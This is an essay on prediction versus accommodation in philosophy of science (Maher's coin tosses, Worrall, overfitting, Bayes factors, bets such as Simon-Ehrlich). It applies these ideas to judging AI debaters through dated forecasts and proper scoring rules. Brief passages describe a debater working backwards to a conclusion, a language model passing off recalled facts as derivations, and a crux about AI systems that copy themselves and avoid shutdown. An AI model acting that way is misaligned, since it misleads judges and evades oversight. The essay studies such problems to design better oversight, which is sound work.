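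### Three senses of novelty

Predictivists usually say that the predicted fact must be novel. The philosopher Deborah Mayo distinguishes several senses of "novel" in *Some Surprising Facts About (the problem of) Surprising Facts*. A fact is temporally novel if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. It is use-novel, or heuristically novel, if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. It is theoretically novel if no available rival already predicts it.

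The extra 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's motion were theoretically novel for general relativity, because Newton's law and the known planets could not account for them, but not temporally novel, because Le Verrier had reported an excess in 1859. Most philosophers also count them as use-novel because they believe Einstein did not build his theory around Mercury, although scholars dispute this. The bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds as it passes the Sun was novel in all three senses when British expeditions measured it during the eclipse of 1919.

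Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, explains why most philosophers now prefer use-novelty to temporal novelty. If Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit in his reasoning, then the match between his theory and the orbit is as impressive as it would have been if astronomers had first measured the orbit in 1916. But use-novelty makes the strength of the evidence depend on what the theorist was thinking. Many philosophers find this odd, and outsiders can rarely check what a theorist was thinking.

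### The dispute since Whewell

William Whewell, a Victorian philosopher of science, argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance and must therefore be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were fit to impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that scientists should not make much of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Keynes held that a mere guess gains no support from being made before the data are seen. He thought people believe otherwise because someone who proposes a hypothesis in advance usually has some other reason for proposing it, and that reason supports the hypothesis along with the data.

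Karl Popper valued prediction because it exposes a theory to the risk of being wrong, which he expected of any scientific theory. He thought that Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis could explain anything that happened, so nothing could count against them. He did not think that surviving the risk made a theory probable. Ronald Giere went further than most predictivists and argued that facts used in building a theory give it no support, because they had no chance of refuting it.

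Giere's view is too strong. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, gives a counterexample. A teacher adds up the test scores of everyone in a class, divides by the number of students and concludes that the result is the class average. She built the hypothesis from the data, but the data could hardly have fitted it if it were false. Mayo cares whether a test is severe, meaning that the hypothesis would probably have failed it if it were false. A novel prediction can be an easy test, because it might well have come true even if the hypothesis were false.

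Some explanations after the fact also survive severe tests. One set of photographs from the 1919 eclipse disagreed with Einstein's prediction, and the astronomers discarded it, arguing that the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The bad result prompted them to look for a fault, but they could investigate separately whether heat had damaged the mirror. Similarly, a debater who blames a failed drug trial on low doses could point to blood tests that show how much of the drug reached the patients.

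Few philosophers now hold that prediction is better in itself than explanation after the fact. The more common view, weak predictivism, is that a successful prediction is a sign of some other merit in a theory or its author. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, points out that predictivism seems to make ignorance a virtue, since it favors a theorist who has not seen a piece of evidence over one who has. He concludes that novelty gives at best a modest advantage in limited circumstances. An AI debate may be one of those circumstances, because the judge knows little about how a debater arrived at its argument.

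### Maher's coin tosses

The best-known argument for predictivism is a thought experiment by Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. Someone tosses an ordinary-looking coin 99 times and gets a random-looking sequence. In one version, a subject who has seen the results reads them back and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. In the other, the subject writes down all 100 results before the first toss, including heads for the 100th, and the first 99 turn out right. People whom Maher asked gave heads on the 100th toss a probability of about one half in the first version and nearly one in the second, even though both subjects assert the same 100 results and the same 99 tosses agree with them.

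Maher derives this difference from assumptions about the subject's method. Leaving out some technical conditions, they are:

1. The method is either completely reliable or no better than random. Maher makes this assumption to simplify the proof, and later showed that he could drop it.
2. The observer is not certain which of the two it is.
3. If the method is random, then a match with the first 99 tosses gives no help with the 100th, whether the subject predicted those tosses or copied them.
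4. Showing a subject the 99 results is not in itself evidence that the subject's method is reliable or unreliable.
5. A subject who has seen the results will always match them. One who is guessing will match them only by luck.
6. Seeing the results does not change how likely a reliable subject is to call heads on the last toss, relative to a guesser.

The argument then takes two steps. Matching 99 tosses in advance is strong evidence of a reliable method, while copying them is none. And a reliable method is certain to be right about the last toss, so anything that makes reliability more probable makes heads more probable too. If $r$ is the probability that the method is reliable, and the coin is fair, then

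$$P(\text{the 100th toss is as stated}) = r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r)$$

Suppose the observer initially gives the subject one chance in a trillion of having a reliable method. A guesser matches 99 tosses about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so after such a success $r$ is practically 1. For the subject who copied, $r$ is still one in a trillion and the probability of heads is still one half. After only ten correct predictions, $r$ would be about one in a billion, because one guesser in 1,024 would also get all ten right.

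Maher stresses that his conclusion can fail. If the observer already knows how reliable the method is, the order of events makes no difference. The order can even count against the predictor. Suppose the experimenter tosses the coin in secret beforehand and runs the copying version whenever the 100th toss was heads. Then letting the subject copy is itself evidence for heads. Maher thought that chemists had reasoned about Mendeleev as his example describes, but Scerri and Worrall reject that reading of the history.

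### Patterns and adjustable parts

Marc Lange changed the example so that the first 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, and both subjects say that the 100th will continue the pattern. The subject who copied the results now seems almost as credible as the one who predicted them. Lange concludes that the order of events was never what mattered. A random-looking list seems to be what philosophers call an arbitrary conjunction, a set of unconnected claims in which confirming some gives no reason to believe the rest. Successful prediction persuades us that something connects the claims after all, whereas in the alternating list we can see the connection ourselves.

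On this account, explaining results after the fact is suspect because it tends to produce a collection of unrelated reasons. If the drug fails and a debater afterwards gives a separate reason for each disappointing figure, confirming one reason doesn't support the others. A single reason that explains all the figures is better, and the judge can see this without knowing when the debater thought of it.

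In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), John Worrall argues that his own theory explains both examples better than Maher or Lange can. He divides a theory into a core claim and free parameters, which are quantities the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that appear when the light passes through two slits. The bands support a particular value for the wavelength, but only for someone who already accepts that light is a wave. They do not support the wave theory itself, because physicists needed them to complete it. If the completed theory then correctly predicts the bands from a single slit, that result supports the whole theory.

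Worrall treats creationism in the same way. A creationist can always add that God made the rocks with the fossils already in them, but the fossils then support that version only for someone who already believes in the creation. He also holds that what matters is whether the theory needed a fact, not whether the theorist used it. *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* finds problems both with this account of parameters and with Worrall's earlier one, which was based on what the theorist actually used. The later account is still more practical for a judge, because he can assess whether an argument needs a fact by reading the argument.

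### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the advantage of prediction by the errors in data. Measurements scatter around the true values, so a curve that passes through every point has copied the errors along with the pattern and will do badly on new points. Statisticians call this overfitting. One way to guard against it is the Akaike information criterion, which in the form the philosophers use gives a model a score of

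$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose a straight line has two parameters and a log-probability of −20, while a wavy curve has ten parameters and fits better, at −15. The line scores −22 and the curve −25, so the line should predict new data better.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor proposes her theory after seeing only part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing hers. If we can examine both theories and work out their scores, how each was made doesn't matter. If we can't, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. Accommodation is not always risky, though. Someone who measures a desk at 150 centimetres with a tape measure and concludes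 that it is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide has fitted her belief to the data and done nothing wrong.

In *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, Douglas and Magnus (2013) object that the argument covers only the step from measurements to a pattern, not the step from a pattern to a theory that explains it. Another difficulty comes from machine learning, where a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses this "benign" overfitting. A penalty for complexity would wrongly lower such a model's score, while testing it on new data would show that it predicts well.

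### What a confirmed forecast does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far a confirmed forecast should move a judge. Let $T$ be a theory, $T'$ its rival and $E$ the observed result. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(T' \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(T')} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid T')}$$

A result multiplies the odds of a theory against its rival by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the theory divided by its probability under the rival.

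In the drug case, let $T$ be the debater's claim that the small trials chose their patients badly and the drug does little for anyone else. Let $T'$ be the claim that the drug works, and suppose for simplicity that one of the two must be true. The large trial has a 90% chance of failing under $T$ and a 10% chance under $T'$, since a drug that works can still fail a trial by chance. If the judge gives $T$ a probability of 12.5%, or odds of 1 to 7, his overall probability of failure is 20%, the figure he gave in March. The table adds a second forecast, about nausea, that the debater might have made.

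| Result | Probability if $T$ is true | Probability if $T'$ is true | Likelihood ratio | Judge's new probability for $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial fails | 90% | 10% | 9 | 56% |
| The trial succeeds | 10% | 90% | 1/9 | 1.6% |
| The drug causes more nausea than a placebo | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 13% |

The forecast about nausea is the most likely to come true, but it provides almost no evidence because the other side expected nausea too. Theoretical novelty matters because a forecast is stronger evidence when the other side does not share it. If the trial fails, the judge's probability rises from 12.5% to 56%, a large increase that is still far from certainty.

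The same arithmetic counts against flexible theories. Suppose one theory has an adjustable part with ten equally likely settings, each of which leads to a different result, while its rival allows only the result that occurs. Once someone has chosen the right setting, both theories fit perfectly. But the flexible theory gave that result a probability of only 10%, so the result shifts the odds towards the rival by a factor of ten. Colin Howson used a related point to argue against predictivism. He argued that a theory with its setting fixed cannot be more probable than the general theory it came from, and that this difference in starting probability accounts for the advantage predictivists credit to prediction. According to the *Introduction* to a journal issue on novel predictions (Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, 2014), Gerhard Schurz's contribution adds the limiting case, in which someone can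 make a general theory fit every possible outcome of an experiment, so no outcome can confirm it.

The formula doesn't include dates, so the likelihood ratio is still 9 if the debater first proposes its theory in December, after reading that the trial failed. But the judge has to multiply that ratio by the odds he would have given the theory before he knew the result, and he may not be able to recover those odds once the theory has begun to look obvious. If he wrote down a probability for the theory in March, he can use that instead.

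As Maher argues, the date also matters when the judge can learn something from it about how the debater works. Suppose the judge thinks a debater is equally likely to understand clinical trials or to be guessing, and that unpopular forecasts come true 70% of the time for debaters that understand and 20% of the time for those that guess. One confirmed forecast multiplies the odds that this debater understands trials by 3.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 78%. An explanation produced in December leaves it at 50% if both sorts of debater can always find one that fits. This difference affects how much the judge should trust the debater about the next drug.

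### When the judge cannot see how an argument was made

Several of these philosophers agree that prediction would matter much less to someone who could see everything relevant about a theory and how its author arrived at it. Douglas and Magnus reply that real scientists never see that much. The judge in an AI debate sees even less. He reads a finished argument and can't tell whether the model reasoned its way to the conclusion or started there and worked backwards.

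If a debater recorded a forecast in March, nobody can have fitted the argument behind it to November's result. The forecast could still be a lucky guess, or the debater could have patched the argument to fit earlier results. But the judge can verify from a time stamp that the forecast came before the result. To verify use-novelty, meaning that the debater did not use the result to build the argument, the judge would need the argument's history.

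Use-novelty is especially hard to verify for a language model, because its training data probably includes most well-known facts from before its knowledge cutoff, the date when that data ends. If a model appears to derive gallium's density from the neighbouring elements, it may be recalling the answer. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit and then publicly "predicts" what she has already found. A language model can do much the same without any intention to deceive. Asking it to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem, because neither the judge nor the developer can confirm that it has done so. Only events after the cutoff avoid the problem, including those that have already happened when the model is asked about them.

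For older facts, the judge can instead ask Worrall's question, which is whether the argument needs the fact to support any of its premises. The opposing debater could help by pointing to a premise that only the fact supports. This check is weaker than a dated forecast, because a model that already knows the fact can search through many respectable arguments for one that happens to lead to it.

A debater may also argue for a position only because the developer assigned it. The philosopher Eric Barnes holds that a prediction carries weight because the predictor endorsed the theory, by giving it a probability, on grounds that did not include the predicted fact. If he is right, a debater deserves no credit for being assigned the side that turns out to be correct. The record should include the debater's own probability.

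Recording forecasts also creates a risk of faked results. Dellsén argues that accommodated data have one advantage, because a scientist who has publicly made a prediction has a motive to fake results that support it, while one who has no hypothesis yet does not. Suppose a theory would have a probability of 80% if a reported result is accurate and 30% if it is not. A reader who is 99% sure the report is accurate should give the theory 79.5%, and one who is 90% sure should give it 75%. The loss in this example is small, and Dellsén regards this advantage of accommodation as compatible with the advantages of prediction. The risk of faking is a further reason to keep whoever records the outcome separate from the debater, as Turtel and colleagues do.

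### Reporting only the hits

A dated forecast can still mislead if it is one of many and the judge hears only about the successes. Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, and picking them out afterwards would have given an investigator no evidence that they were real.

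Suppose a debater's forecasts each have a 50% chance of coming true if its theory is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. If the debater makes only one forecast and it comes true, that favours the theory by 5 to 1. If the debater makes 20 such forecasts and reports only that at least one came true, the report favours the theory by less than 1.2 to 1, because at least one would come true 88% of the time even if the theory were wrong.

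The remedy is to record every forecast before its outcome is known and count them all. If 10 of the 20 come true, the full record favours the theory by about 27,000 to 1. If only 2 do, it counts against the theory by about 1,600 to 1, even though a debater could cite two remarkable successes. These figures assume the forecasts are independent. Forecasts that share a premise, like Mendeleev's five failures among the lanthanides, should each count for less.

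The record has to cover every forecaster as well as every forecast. Syrjänen argues that science produces so many competing theories over so long a period that some are bound to make successful novel predictions, whether or not they are true. The problem is clearer with copies of a language model. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies on ten events that are each as likely to happen as not. One copy can foresee the events and the other 999 guess. On average, about one guesser will also get all ten right, so a copy with a perfect score is only about 50% likely to be the one with foresight. If that copy then predicts ten more such events correctly, the probability rises to 99.9%.

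## Turning a disagreement into forecasts that events can decide

A full record of forecasts helps a judge only if the forecasts bear on the dispute. If two debaters disagree about a drug, perfect records on the weather don't help the judge decide who is right. The debaters need a test forecast, which a debater attaches to its position so that an event can count for or against that position. Finding one is often harder than arguing the case, and several well-known attempts did little to settle the disagreement.

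### What a test forecast needs

Both sides have to agree before the event that their forecasts follow from their positions. Otherwise the loser can dismiss the event as irrelevant. They also have to give the event different probabilities, because an outcome they consider equally likely can't favour either side. Finally, they need a written rule for who decides the outcome, from what source and by when.

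"The drug will fail" doesn't specify what counts as failure. The drug might fail on the trial's main measure but do well on a secondary one, or the company might run out of money and stop the trial. A usable version would be: "By 31 December, the public trial registry will show that the drug did not beat the placebo on the trial's main measure, at the significance level the protocol requires." The forecast also needs a rule for what happens if the registry shows no result by then. Cancelling it would probably remove more failures than successes, because a company with a bad result has a reason to publish late.

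The economist Bryan Caplan ran into this problem with a ten-year bet about terrorism, which he reviewed on Econlib (2018). A reader told him he had lost because the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a co-pilot flew an airliner into a French mountainside, counted as terrorism. Caplan said he would take the same bet again, but only with a data source and an arbiter named in advance.

### A forecast for the summer of 1846

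Suppose that in early July 1846 a judge hears two astronomers. One argues that an unseen planet disturbs Uranus, and the other that gravity does not quite follow Newton's law so far from the Sun. Le Verrier published a position for the planet in June, but no observatory has started to search. The judge could have recorded this:

> By 31 December 1847, two observatories will each report a body that moves against the stars, is farther from the Sun than Uranus, and lies within five degrees of where Le Verrier's June calculation puts the planet on the night they observe it. The president of the Royal Astronomical Society will decide from their published observations.

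The believer in the planet might have given this 60%, allowing for poor star charts and for observers who, like Challis, might see the planet without recognising it. The other astronomer should have given it less than 3%. Even if an undiscovered planet happened to exist, it could be anywhere along the band of sky in which the planets move, and ten degrees is a thirty-sixth of that band. So a sighting would have multiplied the odds in favour of the planet by more than 20.

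The judge would have learned much less if observers had found nothing. That result would have multiplied the odds against the planet by only about 2.4, because the believer had allowed a 40% chance that observers would miss it. The judge could have fixed this by adding a condition that the forecast would count only if an observatory charted every star in the strip, down to an agreed brightness, on at least two nights. The believer would then have had to put the chance of finding the planet at something like 95%, and a failure to find it would have multiplied the odds against it by about 19.

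Several simpler wordings would have failed.

| Wording | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| "An unseen planet disturbs Uranus." | It gives no date and no observation, so a believer could wait for ever. |
| "Uranus will keep drifting away from Bouvard's tables." | Both astronomers expect this. |
| "Astronomers will discover a new planet by the end of 1847." | Astronomers found three asteroids in 1847, and at the time they counted asteroids as planets. |
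| "Astronomers will find a planet about 39 times as far from the Sun as the Earth." | Neptune is 30 times as far, so the forecast fails although the planet exists. |
| "By 1850 most astronomers will believe in the planet." | It measures opinion, which could change without a sighting. |

The wording about distance rested on Bode's law, an auxiliary assumption that neither astronomer in the dispute cared about. It is still the most tempting of these wordings, because both Le Verrier and Adams began from that figure. A judge who asked Le Verrier only for his most precise forecast might well have recorded the wrong one. It would have been safer to record the direction and the distance as separate forecasts and ask both sides to say which one tested the planet's existence.

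### Two theories of consciousness

Consciousness researchers have made a much more elaborate attempt through an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals design an experiment together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports this test of two leading theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a central part. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's capacity to influence itself, and places it mainly at the back of the cortex.

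The mathematical core of either theory is hard to test, so the two camps agreed on forecasts about where and when brain activity should occur. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in February 2023 as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The group, the Cogitate Consortium, announced its first results that June, and *Nature* published the full paper in April 2025.

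The experimenters showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. They scanned 120 of the people with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Researchers who belonged to neither camp collected and analysed the data.

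| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read off what a person sees? | Best at the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too | Faces and objects were distinguishable in both places, but the direction a face was turned only at the back, apart from a weak and doubtful prefrontal signal |
| What happens while the picture stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | A prefrontal burst when the picture appears and another when it goes | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts |
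| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Visual areas with the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory |

Each theory failed a test that its supporters had said mattered. The missing second burst seems the more damaging failure, because the prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the same pictures appeared, and the method did detect paired bursts elsewhere. The missing synchrony at the back of the brain is easier to excuse, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The consortium did find the brief prefrontal link that workspace theory predicts, but with a measure it had not chosen in advance, so the theory's third forecast still failed under the rules both camps had signed.

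The passes are weaker evidence than the failures because the consortium let a theory pass if any one of the features it tested fitted. Integrated information theory therefore passed on duration even though the direction of a face left no lasting trace. Its supporters had also declared the first forecast non-critical, saying that their theory concerns what information does inside a network, not what an outsider can read from it. In their view, that forecast did not fully meet the requirement that it follow from their position.

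Agreeing on rules did not end the hostility. In September 2023, after the first results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes that year as a low point in a debate that had often been acrimonious. When the paper came out, supporters of integrated information theory claimed that two of the three forecasts supported it and conceded the third. Workspace theorists published their own interpretation. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They had foreseen that a theorist could give up the claim about brain regions and keep the mathematics.

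*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper, places more of the blame on the measurements than on the theories. Another group is already trying different measurements, and Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, as described in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Even with better measurements, evidence against these two theories would do little to pick out the right one, because there are many others. PsyPost reports that one author counted more than 200 theories of consciousness in 2024.

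### Two bets

The consciousness results also helped settle a bet. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in June 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* reports that the Cogitate results supported his concession. Both men co-authored the *Nature* paper.

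The bet had a deadline but no arbiter, and its outcome depended on how the word "clear" was interpreted. It was settled easily because Koch was willing to concede. It also tested how fast neuroscience would progress, which is quite different from what the two men disagree about. Chalmers is best known for arguing that even a complete account of how the brain works would leave open why there is any experience at all, and he could have kept that view even if he had lost the bet.

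A bet on metal prices had much better rules. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected growing populations to run short of resources, bet against Julian Simon, a business professor who did not. According to *Betting against* (2006), Ehrlich notionally bought $200 each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and would win if they were worth more in 1990 after inflation. All five fell in price, and he posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. According to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, Ehrlich still thought the prices would rise eventually, but called that "a minor point" compared with the planet's declining capacity to absorb human impacts.

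Ehrlich was right that the bet was a poor test, though his complaint would carry more weight if he had made it in 1980. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, followed the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets, by a wide margin. That period contains 98 ten-year windows, but they overlap so heavily that they amount to only about ten separate tests. The choice of decade seems to have mattered more than the choice of metals. *Sex, Drugs and Economics* (2022) describes a study by Emmett and Grabowski, who found that Ehrlich would probably have lost in the 1980s with almost any selection.

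Longer periods favour Simon again, at least on some figures. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet* summarises an analysis by Hannah Ritchie, in which the winner changes from decade to decade but prices in 2022 were similar to those in 1900. World population grew about fivefold over that period, which counts against the view that more people make metals scarcer, even if Ehrlich would have won most of the short bets. Price changes over ten years mostly reflect booms, slumps and new mines, which neither man's theory was about.

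Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a set of bets closer to their own worries, and he declined. One was that there would be less fertile cropland per person in 2004 than in 1994. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* quotes assessors who award this bet to Ehrlich and Schneider simply because population grew. But Simon could also have expected less land per person, and thought it harmless as long as each field produced more food. So the cropland bet probably didn't meet the requirement, which the metals bet did, that the two sides assign different probabilities to the outcome.

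### Forecasts about AI risk

For some disputes, good test forecasts are hard to find even when capable people spend weeks looking. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration on whether AI will cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The project recruited 11 people who were worried about this and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

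The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall was unrelated to the discussion. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between their estimates.

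The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and most of these had to resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Even this question may be too loosely worded. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether a system would qualify by restarting its own copies when one was switched off, or would have to break into secured computing clusters, which is much harder.

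The figure is low partly because a small probability can multiply while rising only a few percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who would move from 1% to 3.4% if some event happened. That would more than triple his estimate but close little of a gap of more than 20 points. The groups also agreed about much of what would happen first. Both put the chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about what would follow, and when. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

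One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds. A judge could resolve that with a survey, but he would again be measuring opinion. A forecast in 1846 about whether astronomers would come to believe in Neptune would have had the same problem.

### Hanson's case for wagers in science

A wager can reward someone for being right before others agree, and the economist Robin Hanson has made the fullest case for using wagers this way. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, complains that academics "are rewarded mainly for telling a good story, rather than for being right". A similar complaint applies to debaters trained on a judge's verdict. He proposes markets in scientific claims, in which a bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if the claim proves true, and the other pays $10 if it proves false. People then trade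 the coupons separately. If the first sells for $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance that the claim is true.

Hanson's main example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died in 1930. Most geologists rejected the theory until the 1960s. Hanson imagines Wegener offering a small bet at odds that gave his theory a 20% chance. Ignoring the offer would have meant accepting that figure, so his opponents would have had to bet against him. At those odds, a believer pays 20 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if he is right, so he gains 80 cents, while an opponent who is right gains only 20. Wegener's heirs could have sold his bets at a profit as soon as opinion began to shift towards the theory, without waiting for a final ruling.

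The wait weakens the incentive, as Hanson acknowledges. Twenty cents in 1915 that becomes a dollar in 1965 grows by about 3.3% a year, on top of whatever the stake earned in the meantime. A patient opponent could also hold the price down until the believers gave up. Hanson would link large questions to smaller ones that resolve sooner, but this brings back the problem of finding smaller questions that bear on the large ones.

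Critics also objected that such markets would have too few traders for anyone to find a buyer or for prices to be informative. Hanson (1995), in *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?*, answers that a research funder could pay for an automated trader that always offers to buy and sell, so a scientist with new evidence could profit even if nobody else took part. This seems a good answer to the worry about finding a trading partner, but Hanson leaves open whether the funder's money would support more research this way than through ordinary grants.

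Vague claims are harder to deal with. Hanson would let judges rule a claim "too vague", pay authors for claims that attract traders, and have those authors bet that their claims will not be ruled too vague. These measures do not help when a field abandons the concepts a claim relies on, an objection Hanson attributes to Arthur Diamond. For example, a bet on the atomic weight of Mendeleev's ether could not have been settled once physicists stopped believing in the ether. Hanson agrees that markets work better when old claims keep their meaning, but suggests that such changes may be a problem for every way of funding research.

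Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) raises the more basic doubt that most traders will not have run an experiment and so can add only their opinions. Hanson's paper partly answers this with an imaginary laboratory that spends $300,000 measuring the neutrino's mass, bets on its result before announcing it, and makes $400,000. Informed opinion can also be useful without new data. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) reports on a project that repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Traders who bet beforehand did very well at predicting which results would hold up. But a repeat experiment is almost ideal for betting because it has a fixed method and a definite end, so the traders' success is little evidence of how a market would have treated Wegener.

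### Which disputes suit a test forecast

Before recording a forecast, a judge can estimate how much of the disagreement it would settle, as Rosenberg and colleagues did. In the drug case, if the debater who puts failure at 70% accepts the likelihoods given earlier, it must give about a 75% chance to its theory that the small trials chose their patients badly. The judge gives that theory 12.5%, a gap of 62.5 points. If the trial fails, the debater moves to 96% and the judge to 56%. If it succeeds, the debater moves to 25% and the judge to 1.6%. The expected gap afterwards is 27 points using the judge's probability of failure and 35 using the debater's, so the trial should remove roughly half of the disagreement, about ten times as much as the question about METR.

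The trial does so well because the dispute concerns a cause that is already at work and should soon have a visible effect. The same was true of the dispute about Uranus, once Le Verrier had said where to look. Disputes about the long run are harder to settle with forecasts, because whatever happens within a few years usually depends on other things, as metal prices did, or is something both sides expect. Disputes about what a concept means, such as what would count as explaining consciousness, can continue whatever the result, though a forecast may still show that a claim about the brain is weak.

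A debater that picks its own forecast has an incentive to choose one that it will probably win but that hardly matters. The opponent should therefore have to state a probability for the same wording before the judge accepts the forecast. The judge should also write down how much each outcome would change his view.

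## Paying debaters according to what happens

Once two debaters have each put a probability on the same event, a developer can reward them by comparing those probabilities with the outcome. The simplest scheme has three steps:

1. Each debater submits an argument and a probability without seeing its opponent's.
2. The developer stores both submissions until the event resolves.
3. Each debater receives its own score minus its opponent's.

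If $S$ is a proper scoring rule, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two probabilities and $y$ is the outcome, debater A receives

$$R_A = S(p_A, y) - S(p_B, y)$$

and debater B receives the negative of that amount. The game is still zero-sum, as in the 2018 protocol, but the judge's opinion no longer affects who gains. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, trace the rule to Kilgour and Gerchak, who proposed it in 2004 for any number of forecasters. With more than two, each receives its own score minus the average of the others.

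### Why honesty still pays

If both debaters submit at the same time, A can't influence B's probability, so it can't influence B's score either. A therefore does best to maximise its own score, which under a proper scoring rule means stating the probability it believes. This is true even if A thinks B knows more. A then expects to lose, but it would expect to lose by more if it stated any other probability.

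Suppose one debater in the drug case believes the trial has an 80% chance of failing, while its opponent states 10%. The table shows the first debater's rewards under the logarithmic score for three statements it could make. The last two columns give its expected reward, given its belief, against this opponent and against a less extreme one.

| Debater states | Reward if the drug fails | Reward if the drug succeeds | Expected reward, opponent at 10% | Expected reward, opponent at 40% |
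|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.61 | −0.59 | 1.17 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 2.08 | −1.50 | 1.36 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 2.25 | −2.89 | 1.22 | 0.20 |

A stronger opponent lowers every expected reward by the same amount, so 80% remains the best thing to state.

The debater's 80% forecast may be wrong. If the true probability of failure is $q$, its average reward is $2.08q - 1.50(1-q)$, which is zero when $q$ is about 42%. So it can overestimate the risk by almost 40 percentage points and still earn a positive reward on average, because its opponent's forecast scores even worse. Under the Brier score, the break-even point is always halfway between the two forecasts, which here is 45%.

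Even with this margin for error, a debater expects to gain less by exaggerating. If it thinks the probability is 45%, it still expects to gain 0.11 by stating 80%, but it would expect to gain 0.41 by stating 45%.

Small advantages take much longer to show. If a debater correctly states 55% and its opponent states 50%, the debater gains 0.005 per question on average, but it gains or loses about 0.1 on any single question. It would need about 1,600 independent questions before its expected total gain was twice the typical size of the random variation in that total.

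Scoring both debaters on the same questions also stops them from improving their records by answering only easy ones. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows how strong this incentive is for a forecaster who wants a low average Brier penalty. If her average is 0.09, she should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows the probability exactly.

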